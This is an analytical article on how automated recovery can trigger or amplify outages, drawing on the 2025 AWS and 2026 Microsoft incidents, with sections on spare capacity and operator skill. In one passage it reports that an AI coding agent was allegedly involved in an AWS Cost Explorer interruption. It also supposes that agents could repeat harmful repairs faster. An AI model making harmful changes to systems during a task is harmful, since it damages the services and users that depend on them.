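Pooling observations helps engineers locate a fault. They can't tell from one lost packet which switch dropped it, but data from thousands of servers may show that the failing paths share a switch. Azure's engineers matched disk failures on virtual machines to maps of the network and traced many of them to overloaded storage or to switches that had restarted unexpectedly. Li and Huang (2024), in a later talk also titled *Gray Failure*, presented Azure's use of differential observability as established practice. Measurements taken deep inside the system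 can still miss what users experience, while those taken near the applications may show a fault only after the layers in between have stopped masking it. Most minor faults never become serious, so a monitor that reacts to all of them will raise many false alarms.

Customers can also do their own monitoring. In another example from AWS, a network fault breaks some of the connections between a customer's servers in one zone (a separate group of data centres) and a database in another, but the servers and the database all still pass their health checks. A customer who counts failed connections can spot the fault and move the work to other zones if there is room. Moving to a different region is harder and can lose recent data, because copies between regions lag behind. Many customers wait for the fault to end.

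Detecting silent corruption requires checking the results themselves. Running every calculation on two chips would expose many errors but would roughly double the computing needed. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* describes checksums as a less compute-intensive way to detect and correct errors in the matrix arithmetic that AI models use.

An AI agent's repairs also need a later check. Restarting a service and repeating the trigger is simple in a benchmark but risky in a live system, where engineers may not know what the trigger was. It is safer to log every automatic repair and count how often the same component needs one. Operators still have to respond sensibly to repeated repairs. At Azure, a failure detector eventually detected that the data server kept restarting, but then removed the server, which made the shortage worse.

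## When has automated recovery made an outage worse?

In the Azure storage failure, repair software removed servers from use when the service was already short of them. Two larger outages, at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 and Microsoft 365 in November 2026, followed a similar course. Both companies published detailed, step-by-step accounts.

Automation can contribute to an outage in three ways. It can trigger a failure, amplify one by spreading or prolonging it, or hide a defect beforehand by masking the small failures that would have led engineers to it. One outage can involve all three, but there is much less evidence for the third than for the other two.

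### An empty address record at AWS

Late on 19 October 2025, programs lost their connection to DynamoDB, a database service in AWS's Northern Virginia region that many other AWS services depend on. The fault was in DynamoDB's entry in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a service's name into the numerical addresses of its machines.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that two kinds of program keep these entries up to date. A Planner monitors the load balancers, which share out incoming traffic, and regularly writes a new plan of which ones to use. An Enactor then copies the plan into DNS. AWS runs three Enactors independently in separate zones, so that updates continue if one of them fails. That night, two of them interfered with each other:

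1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, and then met unusually long delays as it worked through the list of DNS entries.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every entry.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
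4. The second Enactor ran its routine clean-up, which deletes plans that are many generations old. It deleted the plan that the slow Enactor had just put into force, and all of DynamoDB's addresses disappeared.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying a new plan, so the automation could not undo the deletion. Engineers traced the problem to DNS after 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after the failure began.

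Automation triggered this failure. The failure also needed at least two Enactors, so the redundancy that protects AWS when one crashes made it possible. It's unclear whether a single Enactor would have been safer, because AWS doesn't say how many crashes the other two had covered for.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a related failure in February 2026, when an automated clean-up job read an empty value as "all". In both cases the software ran as written, but it didn't check whether what it was about to remove was still in use.

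### An overload that outlasts its cause

AWS customers had trouble for about 11 more hours after DynamoDB recovered. Much of the trouble began in EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines.

A management program in EC2 holds a lease on each physical server, a temporary claim that it must renew by checking the server's state every few minutes. The checks depend on the DynamoDB database, so leases gradually expired across the region while it was unreachable. Virtual machines already running continued normally, but EC2 can't start a new one on a server without a lease.

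When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew all the expired leases at once. There were so many that its attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue, so the program stayed busy without making progress. AWS calls this congestive collapse and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other remedies, engineers restricted incoming work and restarted some of the program's machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

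Computer scientists use the term "metastable failure" for an overload that keeps itself going after its trigger is gone. To illustrate, suppose a server can handle C = 100 requests a second and users send L = 80 new ones. If a request gets no answer within a second, the user's program sends it once more. Normally the server answers every request quickly and has capacity to spare.

Now suppose the server freezes for ten seconds. About 1,500 requests pile up, including the repeats. When the server resumes, it handles them in order, but by the time it reaches each one, the program that sent it has stopped waiting. Every new request now also waits too long and is sent twice, so 160 requests arrive each second at a server that can handle 100. The queue grows by 60 a second even though the server is working normally again.

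In general, if each program retries r times, the overload sustains itself as long as

L(1 + r) > C.

A healthy server needs only a load L below its capacity C. When L is between C/(1 + r) and C, the server can therefore settle into either of two states at the same load, answering every request or answering almost none in time.

| Retries per request | New requests a second below which the server recovers by itself |
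|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 33 |
| 3 | 25 |

Retrying is a form of automated recovery, and it works well when a single request gets lost. In the model, though, each additional retry makes it harder for the server to recover from a freeze. A service with less headroom is more likely to be in the vulnerable range. To break the loop, engineers can keep new requests below the figure in the table until the queue has drained, or they can discard the queue. Engineers at AWS did both. Afterwards the server can take its full load of 80 again, which is why restarting systems and slowly letting users back in can end an outage even if nobody has repaired a fault.

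The model is exaggerated in one respect. Its server wastes time on requests that nobody is waiting for, but engineers can write software that discards them.

### Healthy machines taken out of service

EC2's recovery left a backlog in the program that sends each new virtual machine its network settings. From 5:30 a.m., new machines started without working network connections, which caused problems in AWS's network load balancers.

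A separate system tests the load balancers and removes any that fail. It had begun bringing new virtual machines into service before their network settings arrived, so some tests failed even though the load balancer and the servers behind it were working. When the next test succeeded, the system put the load balancer back. This was the reverse of a gray failure, because the monitor reported healthy components as faulty, and the damage came from software acting on those reports.

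The constant switching increased the testing system's load and slowed its tests, which set off automatic failovers that took whole zones of load-balancing capacity out of use. Some customers were left with too little capacity for their traffic. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the automatic failovers, all the healthy load balancers came back into service, and the connection errors stopped. The engineers turned the failovers back on at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered.

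The engineers disabled the recovery mechanism, changed little else, and the fault it had been causing went away. This is unusually clear evidence that automation made the outage worse.

Other services had smaller versions of the same problem. In Lambda, which runs customers' code on request, the mistaken test results caused working machines to be terminated before EC2 could replace them. Redshift, a data-analysis service, automatically replaces machines whose login credentials have expired. It started replacements that could not finish, which left the databases unusable, and staff restored the last of them the following day.

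Some of the automation worked. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but then received invalid account data and locked out legitimate users. Its designers had prepared it only for a data source that failed to respond.

### How Microsoft's gateway servers failed

On 12 November 2026, people in more than 70 countries lost access to their Microsoft email for almost 24 hours. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) lists cancelled operations at British hospitals and disrupted courts in several countries, and cites a consultancy's estimate of about $7 billion in losses.

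The failure occurred in a network gateway, a large group of servers that receive users' connections and pass them to services such as Exchange Online, which handles email. In July, Microsoft had installed a software change on these servers with a defect that caused no harm until they were under heavy load. Parts of a program then competed for something that only one of them could use at a time, and requests piled up until the server stopped responding. Exame's *Por que o Outlook caiu?* (2026) reprints in full an account of the incident by Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president. He wrote that the defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and that Microsoft's load tests had concentrated on weaker machines.

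Microsoft has two such gateways so that many services can switch to the other if one has trouble. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing fault in the eastern United States interrupted Teams, its chat and meeting service, and software moved Teams traffic to the gateway that Exchange Online used. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* cites Microsoft's final report for this. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was already offline. It ran without visible trouble for another 15 hours, until North American traffic reached its daily peak.

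Then servers began to lock up. Traffic-management software sent their users to servers that still worked, which pushed those servers past the point where the defect took effect, and the cycle repeated. Once North American capacity ran out, the software sent traffic to other regions. The gateway has internal barriers to contain a failure, but Exame quotes Lamanna as writing that a separate problem stopped them from working. Most of the damage happened in less than two hours.

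This hypothetical example shows how conditions that were harmless separately could bring down the gateway together. Suppose the gateway has 100 servers that can each carry 100 units of traffic, but the defect makes a server lock up above 85 units. Peak traffic is 6,600 units, and Teams adds 800.

| Situation | Units per working server | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 servers, no Teams traffic | 66 | Normal |
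| All 100 servers, with Teams | 74 | Normal |
| 14 servers offline, no Teams | 77 | Normal |
| 14 servers offline, with Teams | 86 | First servers lock up |
| 10 more servers locked up | 97 | Others follow |
| Half of the 86 locked up | 172 | Collapse |

In the fourth row, the defect causes rerouting to turn a small excess into a complete failure, because the same traffic goes to fewer and fewer servers. Without the defect, this row would be harmless too. If the software had instead refused 2% of connections, which engineers call load shedding, every server would have stayed below 85 and nearly all users would have kept their service.

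The calculation also explains why recovery was so slow. With the defect still present, the peak load would need at least 88 servers, and only 86 are available, so restarting them all would not be enough. After a repair, 74 would be enough, but they would have to come back at roughly the same time. Microsoft had the same problem when waiting users overloaded the restarted servers, which locked up again. Its automatic recovery tools had not been built for such a widespread failure. Engineers eventually took large groups of servers out of service, sometimes more than half a region, and repaired them before letting users back in. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) lists five steps for each server, including two restarts.

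Whether this was a metastable failure depends partly on the definition. The waiting traffic kept the servers down as the retry model describes, and presumably would have done so even after the daily peak had passed. But the defect was still there, so engineers could not have ended the outage for good just by emptying the queues. AWS's lease problem is a clearer example of a metastable failure.

Automatic failover helped some users during the same outage. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive moved to the other gateway and recovered earlier, and Teams chats and meetings worked most of the time. Exchange Online could not switch gateways "for scale reasons", according to the preliminary report quoted in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

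Microsoft's accounts disagree on two details. Lamanna's statement of 16 November attributed the missing 14% of capacity to an unrelated problem the day before, while Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes it to planned maintenance. Lamanna also wrote that more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive at the worst point, but IBTimes UK and El Cronista, which both draw on the final report, apply that figure to North America only. The later account deserves more weight because Microsoft had longer to investigate. It is also more worrying in a way, because it means that only the defect was out of the ordinary. Microsoft states that the maintenance, the Teams traffic and the daily peak would normally have been harmless even in combination.

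### Did automation hide these weaknesses?

Both outages began with defects that nobody knew about, but this alone doesn't show that automation masked them. To mask a defect, automation must have corrected some effect of it before the outage, which is impossible if the defect had no effects until then.

AWS describes the fault in its Enactors as an unlikely accident of timing and mentions no earlier near misses. Enactors routinely retry when they get in each other's way, so less serious delays may have occurred before without drawing attention. Microsoft's defect was on servers around the world for more than three months, and Lamanna wrote that the company observed no problems in that time. A few servers might have locked up and had their users quietly moved elsewhere, but nothing in the published accounts confirms this.

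The best evidence for masking at Microsoft is a remark about the gateway's history. According to an internal memo that Reuters reviewed, Lamanna told colleagues that the component had gone through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". IBTimes UK notes that he was referring to the component, not the July defect. If those failures were acceptable because rerouting kept users from noticing them, automation may well have made the gateway look sturdier than it was. But the remark reached the public at third hand, and neither the remark nor the reporting explains what the failures were.

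Hidden defects become harder to fix with age. Microsoft can normally undo a faulty change quickly, but its tools for this are meant for recent changes. The July change was several months old, so engineers had to write and distribute a new fix.

The failure was also hard to understand as it happened. The outage began at 16:20 UTC, and El Cronista reports that Microsoft did not establish until 19:20 that the cause was missing servers, not a surge in traffic. The two look alike from the outside because both overload each working server. Most of the servers that failed had probably been down for an hour by then. The memo that passed on Lamanna's remark, which Mint's *What is ‘Code Red’ declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage* also quotes, described a "fog of war". Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats while the data they needed was scattered across several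 tracking systems.

### The dispute over AI

Microsoft's outage coincided with several others. On 13 November the FAA, the US aviation regulator, halted departures nationwide. A few days later, some Chase customers couldn't use their bank accounts and United Airlines briefly delayed flights. Many people online blamed AI agents, and the US Secretary of Homeland Security suggested that AI systems that write and change code might be contributing.

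The organisations' explanations don't point to a common cause. Microsoft described its outage as "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI". Walker (2026) reports in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that Chase blamed an internal software bug, while the FAA blamed a flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment. The FAA's contractor traced the failure to incompatible routers. These are the organisations' own findings, and a company has reasons to play down any part its AI products had in an outage. In Microsoft's case, however, the published mechanism explains the failure without AI. The gateway software competed for a shared resource, and the traffic software followed its usual procedure for dead servers.

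The experts Walker interviewed disagreed about what, if anything, the outages had in common. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the monitoring company Honeycomb, said they had very little in common and described cascading failures as a decades-old problem. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, warned that people tend to find patterns in coincidences. David Woods, who studied decompensation, thought companies were making complex systems run faster and more cheaply while cutting tests and safeguards. The companies' separate findings don't refute his explanation, because it doesn't depend on a shared software fault.

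Outage counts are weak evidence for coincidence. Downdetector, a website where users report problems, received nearly 6 million US reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But it counted only three major outages in the preceding 30 days, compared with a typical five. The number of reports mostly reflects how many people an outage affects, so one failure of a widely used email service can produce a record week. If major outages occurred independently at an average rate of five every 30 days, about one week in nine would have three or more.

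AI could also contribute to outages indirectly. Walker says companies are rushing to update old software because AI models have become so good at finding security flaws, and that people have a growing volume of AI-assisted code to review. Either could lead to more mistakes. Testing this would take data from before and after the rush began on how often companies change their software and how often those changes fail, since the November outages alone are not enough evidence.

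A smaller AWS incident in December 2025 interrupted Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, was involved, but Amazon denied that AI was the cause. If an agent made a harmful change that a person had given it permission to make, two people could agree on every event and still disagree about the cause. An incident report would be more useful if it stated which action started the failure, who or what took it, and which safeguard should have prevented it.

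Whatever role AI had in these incidents, an AI agent that restarts servers or moves traffic would face the same feedback loops that the older software faced in the two large outages. It might notice that its repairs were making the outage worse, or it might carry out the same repairs faster.

### Limits on automatic recovery

Most of the changes the two companies announced limit what their automation can do. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the timing fault and added protection against incorrect plans. It is also capping how much capacity a load balancer can remove when tests fail, and will slow incoming work in EC2 based on queue length. Microsoft is working on load shedding, and Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) reports that the company also plans to divide the gateway into smaller zones and change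 how Teams traffic responds to a failure.

Such limits can also keep broken servers in use. As an illustration, suppose a load balancer may remove at most 20% of its servers. If faulty tests mark 80% of them as broken, the cap keeps three quarters of those in service. But if 40% of the servers really are broken, the cap leaves half of them in use, and a quarter of all requests go to servers that can't answer them. A cap is a good choice if faulty tests are more likely than the simultaneous failure of many servers. That is often plausible, because one fault in a testing system can affect every result, but operators have to judge it for each service.

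AWS also plans to test the recovery of EC2's leases regularly, in addition to its earlier tests of operation at large scale. Recovery code runs rarely and under conditions that ordinary testing doesn't reproduce, such as every server needing attention at once.

Microsoft also aims to resolve future worldwide incidents within an hour, and plans to have AI agents help engineers diagnose problems. One executive wants the company to be able to distribute its most urgent security fixes worldwide within an hour. In a recent incident, an urgent production fix took five to six days to spread worldwide. Faster distribution would close security holes sooner but leave less time to catch a bad fix on a few servers before it reached the rest. Slow distribution seems to have limits as well, since Microsoft spread the July change over several weeks and still missed the defect.

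### The recoveries nobody reports

Companies write detailed reports when automated recovery fails, but usually write none when software successfully moves users away from a dead server. A collection of outage reports will therefore make automated recovery look worse than it is. "No one notices when things go right," Fong-Jones told Walker. Lamanna wrote, without giving figures, that the kind of rerouting that spread Microsoft's failure happens often and normally keeps the service running.

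Whether automated recovery reduces total downtime could depend on the missing figures. As an illustration, suppose that automatic rerouting spares 1% of users a ten-minute interruption each time it works, but causes a 24-hour outage for everyone once in ten years. The outage adds an average of 144 minutes of downtime per user per year. Each successful rerouting saves an average of 0.1 minutes per user, so the automation reduces total downtime if it succeeds more than 1,440 times a year. A service with thousands of servers could easily exceed that number, but a small one might not.

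Adding up minutes probably understates the harm of the large outage. A hospital can wait ten minutes for its email, even many times a year, but a day without it may mean cancelled operations, and other hospitals lose their email on the same day. The calculation also assumes that nobody would have rerouted the traffic without automation. Engineers would have rerouted some of it by hand, more slowly, and could have made the same mistake.

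## Does automation use up spare capacity?

Microsoft's gateway ran for 15 hours without visible trouble while nearly 14% of its capacity was offline, so a manager looking for savings might have concluded that it didn't need that capacity. Automation makes such cuts more tempting. If software predicts demand more accurately, a company needs less equipment to cover forecasting errors. If software can replace a failed machine in seconds, idle machines seem unnecessary. The company can keep the spare capacity and run a safer service, or give it up to lower costs or raise output.

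Safety researchers use the term "law of stretched systems" for the tendency to use up the capacity that an improvement frees. *Going Solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005), a paper on hospitals, takes the law as a premise and quotes Larry Hirschhorn's version, which holds that systems always run at full capacity because people use each improvement or new technology to get more out of them. Read literally, the law is false, since many systems have plenty of idle capacity. It is more useful as a prediction that managers will respond to an improvement by raising the load or removing equipment, which researchers can check case by case.

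### Why a small cut can matter a lot

As an illustration, if a group of servers running at 80% of capacity loses 14% of its machines, the rest must run at 93% (80/86) to carry the same load. If the group had been running at 88%, the same loss would push demand to 102% of the remaining capacity.

Users would notice delays well before demand reached 100% of capacity. In the simplest queueing model, where each server has its own line of randomly arriving requests, the average time to answer a request is its handling time divided by (1 − load).

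| Load before | Answer time before, in handling times | Load after losing 14% of servers | Answer time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 | 70% | 3.3 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 81% | 5.4 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 93% | 14.3 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 99% | 86 |
| 88% | 8.3 | 102% | grows without limit |

The company gets 10% more work from the same machines by raising utilization from 80% to 88%. But a loss of capacity that would have nearly tripled response times at 80% now overloads the service.

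Many real services share one queue among many servers, which keeps responses fast until the load is much closer to 100%. Customers might hardly notice a rise in load from 80% to 88% on an ordinary day. But a shared queue won't prevent long delays once demand exceeds capacity.

### Memory limits at Google

Google gives each program in its data centres a memory limit and may stop copies of the program that exceed it. Engineers used to set these limits themselves, and set them far higher than the programs needed. Google charged teams for the memory they reserved, but this had only a limited effect because the harm from running out of memory outweighed any savings from reserving less.

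Google's Autopilot software sets each program's memory limit based on its past use. Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) report in *Autopilot* that programs managed by its machine-learning method left 23% of their memory unused on average, compared with 46% for programs whose owners set the limits. These were different programs, so the two figures don't measure the effect of switching to Autopilot. The paper's data on 500 programs that switched provide a better comparison. Their average unused share fell from 75% in the month before to 20% in the month after, and their total unused memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162.

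Memory failures also fell. The 500 programs had 348 program-days with at least one such failure in the month before the switch and 48 afterwards. Rzadca and colleagues also counted serious days, when a program's failures exceeded four or a seventh of its copies, whichever was greater. A group of 5,000 programs under the machine-learning method had 109 such days in a month, compared with 862 and 1,059 in two equally large groups with manual limits.

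Much of the memory that Autopilot removed was therefore probably surplus. People had set limits too high for most programs and too low for some, and they rarely changed them. Autopilot adjusted limits a few hundred times as often. But the researchers could not assign large programs at random, because the owners had to consent. Almost all of the 500 programs also moved from hard limits to soft ones when they switched to Autopilot. This may account for part of the improvement, because a soft limit lets a program borrow memory that other programs on the machine aren't using. The program can't borrow that memory if the others need it at the same time.

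A system that learns from recent use can also count an emergency reserve as waste. When Autopilot's simpler method weights memory use by age, the weight halves every 48 hours, so a surge from 30 days ago counts for less than a ten-thousandth as much as one today. A program that has to take over another data centre's users once a year would look oversized for the rest of the year. Google's engineers added a setting for this case that raises a program's limits enough for it to take over immediately, but a team has to choose it.

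Rzadca and colleagues write that tighter limits slow the future expansion of Google's infrastructure, so Google took at least part of the gain as lower costs. *Take it to the Limit* (Bashir, Deng and colleagues, 2021) describes software that predicts a whole machine's peak use and then promises programs more capacity than the machine has, much as airlines oversell seats. On the Google machines where it ran, usable processor capacity rose by 10–16% compared with no overselling. In simulations, it also made fewer errors than methods based on each program's allocation. Google kept stretching its systems, as the law predicts, but neither paper found that ordinary reliability suffered. Neither establishes how a system with less spare capacity would cope with the loss of a whole data centre.

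### Power reserves and line ratings

Elia, which runs Belgium's high-voltage grid, keeps reserves to correct unexpected shortages and surpluses of power. *Dynamic sizing of FRR needs* (Elia, 2017) explains that Elia used to calculate the amount once a year for the next year. Elia now calculates it every day with software developed by N-SIDE. The software uses machine learning and simulation to estimate the risk in each hour of the following day. N-SIDE's *Dimensioning of balancing capacity* lists forecasts of demand, wind, sunshine and temperature among the software's inputs.

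*Dynamic dimensioning approach for operating reserves*, by De Vos, Stevens and colleagues, reports that in a trial on the Belgian system, the method managed reliability better while reducing the average reserve that Elia would have to contract. Bouso's *Dimensioning of balancing capacity* puts the reduction at up to 64 megawatts of reserve against shortages and up to 46 against surpluses. N-SIDE's *Machine learning for a dynamic sizing of Elia balancing reserves* claims a lower volume more than 85% of the time and expected savings of over €2 million a year, but these are a developer's figures for a trial. Elia also expected wind and solar power to increase its reserve needs, so the method may slow the growth of its reserves without shrinking them.

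The main safeguard is that the reserve requirement rises on risky days, but this depends on recognising those days. Suppose a grid needs 800 megawatts of reserve on 300 calm days a year and 1,100 on 65 stormy ones. With a fixed reserve of 1,000, it is 100 megawatts short on every stormy day. Setting the reserve daily requires only 853 megawatts on average and, with perfect forecasts, prevents any shortage. But if the software mistakes one stormy day in ten for a calm one, the grid is 300 megawatts short on six or seven days a year. Whether these rarer shortages, each three times as large, are an improvement depends on how quickly the damage grows with the size of the shortage.

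Elia also counts on help that it has not contracted. It takes account of reserves shared between grids when it decides how much reserve to buy (Elia, 2022), and its *Study on the daily prediction of non-contracted balancing energy bids* (2021) compares algorithms for forecasting what suppliers will offer voluntarily. Counting on this help lets Elia buy less reserve without removing any power plants, but neighbouring grids may need the same help on the same day.

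Dynamic line ratings apply a similar idea to power lines. Current heats a line and makes it sag, so operators limit the current. A traditional rating is fixed and assumes hot weather with little wind, whereas a dynamic rating follows the actual weather. Heating rises with the square of the current, so if the sun's heat is ignored, a wind that doubles the cooling lets the line carry about 41% more current. On an unusually hot, still day, the dynamic rating can be lower than the fixed one, which prevents an overload that operators might otherwise miss.

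A power line with a fixed rating has unplanned spare capacity on every cool or windy day. Operators who schedule power up to the dynamic rating use that capacity, and if the wind drops unexpectedly, they have to reduce the flow before the line overheats. They can keep some capacity spare by scheduling somewhat less than the forecast allows.

### What better forecasts do to safety stock

Warehouses hold safety stock in case customers buy more than expected before the next delivery. A standard formula for it is

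safety stock = zσ√L,

where σ is the typical daily forecasting error, L is the number of days until delivery, and z depends on how often the company will accept running out. For a 1% chance of running out, z is about 2.33. With an error of 100 units a day and a delivery time of nine days, the company needs about 700 units (illustrative). If a learned model halves the error, 350 are enough for the same 1% chance.

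The old safety stock of 700 units also protected against interruptions in supply. If the supplier's factory closes and customers buy 200 units a day, the old stock lasts three and a half days and the new stock less than two. The formula accounts for errors in forecasting demand but not for factory closures, so software that follows it can halve this protection without anyone deciding to.

The formula shows how much stock a company could cut, but it isn't evidence that companies do so. A retailer could instead keep all 700 units, and forecasting errors would almost never cause it to run out. Researchers couldn't tell which it had chosen from total stock levels, because those also change with interest rates, product ranges and delivery times. They would need each product's forecasting error and safety stock before and after the new software was introduced, and how long the stock lasted when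 a supplier failed.

### Buyers who disappeared

A market's spare capacity is the amount that traders are ready to buy when others need to sell. Market makers supply much of it by continuously offering to buy and sell, and many now use automated systems. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of findings from an investigation by staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

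By that afternoon, offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had already fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

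High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly, were probably among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then began to sell. As they traded with one another, volume rose, and the mutual fund's program sold faster in response. In 14 seconds the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning level. The exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices stabilised.

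Trading volume was a misleading measure of spare capacity that day. The high-frequency traders typically held no more than three or four thousand contracts in either direction, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 and could only pass the contracts on.

The shortage then spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically, as designed, so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Some market makers returned with worse prices or smaller offers, and others withdrew. A few shares traded for a penny because there were no higher offers to buy. Pausing protected each firm, but so many paused at once that the market lost much of its capacity.

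*The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the previous three days. This fits the regulators' figures. The automated reserve was probably just as small on those days, when nobody needed more. The crash shows that heavy trading can make a small reserve look large, but it doesn't establish that automation reduced the market's capacity, because human dealers can also stop buying in a panic.

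A milder withdrawal occurred on 5 August 2024. Before US markets opened, the VIX, an index of expected share-price swings calculated from option prices, rose by 180% to almost 66. *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024* (Todorov and Vilkov, 2024) attributes much of the rise to market makers, who widened the gap between their buying and selling prices and offered to trade smaller amounts. On some options the gap exceeded 80% of the price, compared with about 25% on other days. The VIX uses quoted prices, so it jumped without an unusual volume of trades, and it fell to about 39 by the close as traders returned. The missing trading capacity made the market look worse than it was. Todorov and Vilkov don't separate automated market makers from others.

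The US government bond market has had similar episodes. *Treasury Market Trading Stayed Orderly In April* (Yung, 2025) reports that trading became harder after the tariff announcement of April 2025 but that the market kept working. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes another brief decline in liquidity, followed by a recovery. Market makers can evidently pull back without causing anything close to a crash.

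### When less capacity is enough

Defenders of leaner systems can point to Autopilot, where unused memory and failures fell together. They can also argue that a company needs less spare capacity if it can quickly move that capacity to where it is needed. Suppose four services keep equal reserves, each large enough for 99% of days. If their needs vary independently and follow a bell curve, a shared reserve half the size of the four combined would also cover 99% of days. Automation makes such sharing practical, because people could not move thousands of jobs between machines every minute.

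The saving depends on the services not needing the reserve at the same time. If their needs always rose and fell together, the shared reserve would run out on 12% of days, while four separate reserves would still run out on only 1%. Operators must also be able to move the capacity during an emergency. In the AWS outage of October 2025, EC2 could not start new virtual machines for hours, so customers who had planned to rent more in an emergency could not count on getting them.

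To start separating surplus from needed reserve, a company can calculate its peak load as a percentage of the capacity that would remain after the largest loss it plans for. In the server example, this figure rises from 93% to 102%. If the figure rises every year while incidents fall, the company is becoming more efficient but less safe in an emergency. It should also log how much of its reserve each disturbance used and how quickly that capacity became available. Capacity that no disturbance has used may be surplus, but only if the log includes the kind of emergency it was meant for.

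An experiment would give stronger evidence. Engineers could reduce the reserves of a randomly chosen half of their services, remove the same share of machines from each half at a busy hour, and compare the delays. They would have to start with services that can safely fail.

Grids and markets need different data. Elia could publish how often its reserves fell short on days that the software had classed as low-risk. An exchange could record market makers' net purchases during earlier price falls. On 6 May 2010, high-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 E-Mini contracts in the four minutes from 2:41 p.m., but sold about 2,000 more than they bought.

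## Do operators lose the ability to take over?

Human operators are also a reserve. Companies pay them to watch systems that mostly run themselves because they may have to take over when the software can't fix a problem. Unlike a spare server, an operator who has had little to do for years may have become worse at the job. If better automation cuts handovers from ten a year to one, collapses become rarer only if the operators' failure rate per handover rises less than tenfold. How much it rises depends on what operators lose when they stop doing the work.

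### Why automation leaves the hardest work to people

The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants, where operators control flows, temperatures and pressures. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers automate what they can and leave operators "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Those tasks tend to be rare and confusing. Operators used to prepare for them by doing easier work every day, but automation removes that work.

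Bainbridge cites studies of operators who had to move a process to a new setting. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly, while novices made it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years only watching the plant may control it like a novice. When the output starts to swing, the expert can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was too strong. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill then than on an ordinary day.

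Operators' knowledge fades as well, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. A manager who looks only at the incident record would probably decide the opposite. She argues from earlier studies and doesn't estimate how often operators fail. She also makes an exception for systems with frequent alarms, where operators get plenty of practice in their normal work.

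### Skill, awareness and attention

Operators can lose three things that they need at a handover, and they lose them at very different speeds.

| What operators lose | When they lose it | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Skill and knowledge | Over months or years without practice | Work by hand, simulators |
| Awareness of the system's current state | As soon as they stop following it closely | Time to catch up, clear displays, a part in decisions |
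| Attention to the automation | After about half an hour of watching | Alarms, rotation between tasks |

Training may restore operators' skills without restoring their knowledge of the system's current state. A power grid operator can't learn from a simulator which lines are out of service tonight. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from software within two minutes has no time to do this, however skilled they are.

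According to experiments Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms to detect problems, which raises the question of who will notice a broken alarm. Some plants have made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

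Asking operators how much they trust the software is a poor way to check whether they are watching it. According to slides from a 2021 National Academies presentation, trust and dependence are often only weakly related. People don't use automation they trust if they enjoy doing the task themselves, and they use automation they distrust if they are overloaded or their employer insists. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

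### How well pilots fly without automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. Over two sessions totaling about five hours, they flew arrivals, approaches and abandoned landings with different parts of the automation switched on.

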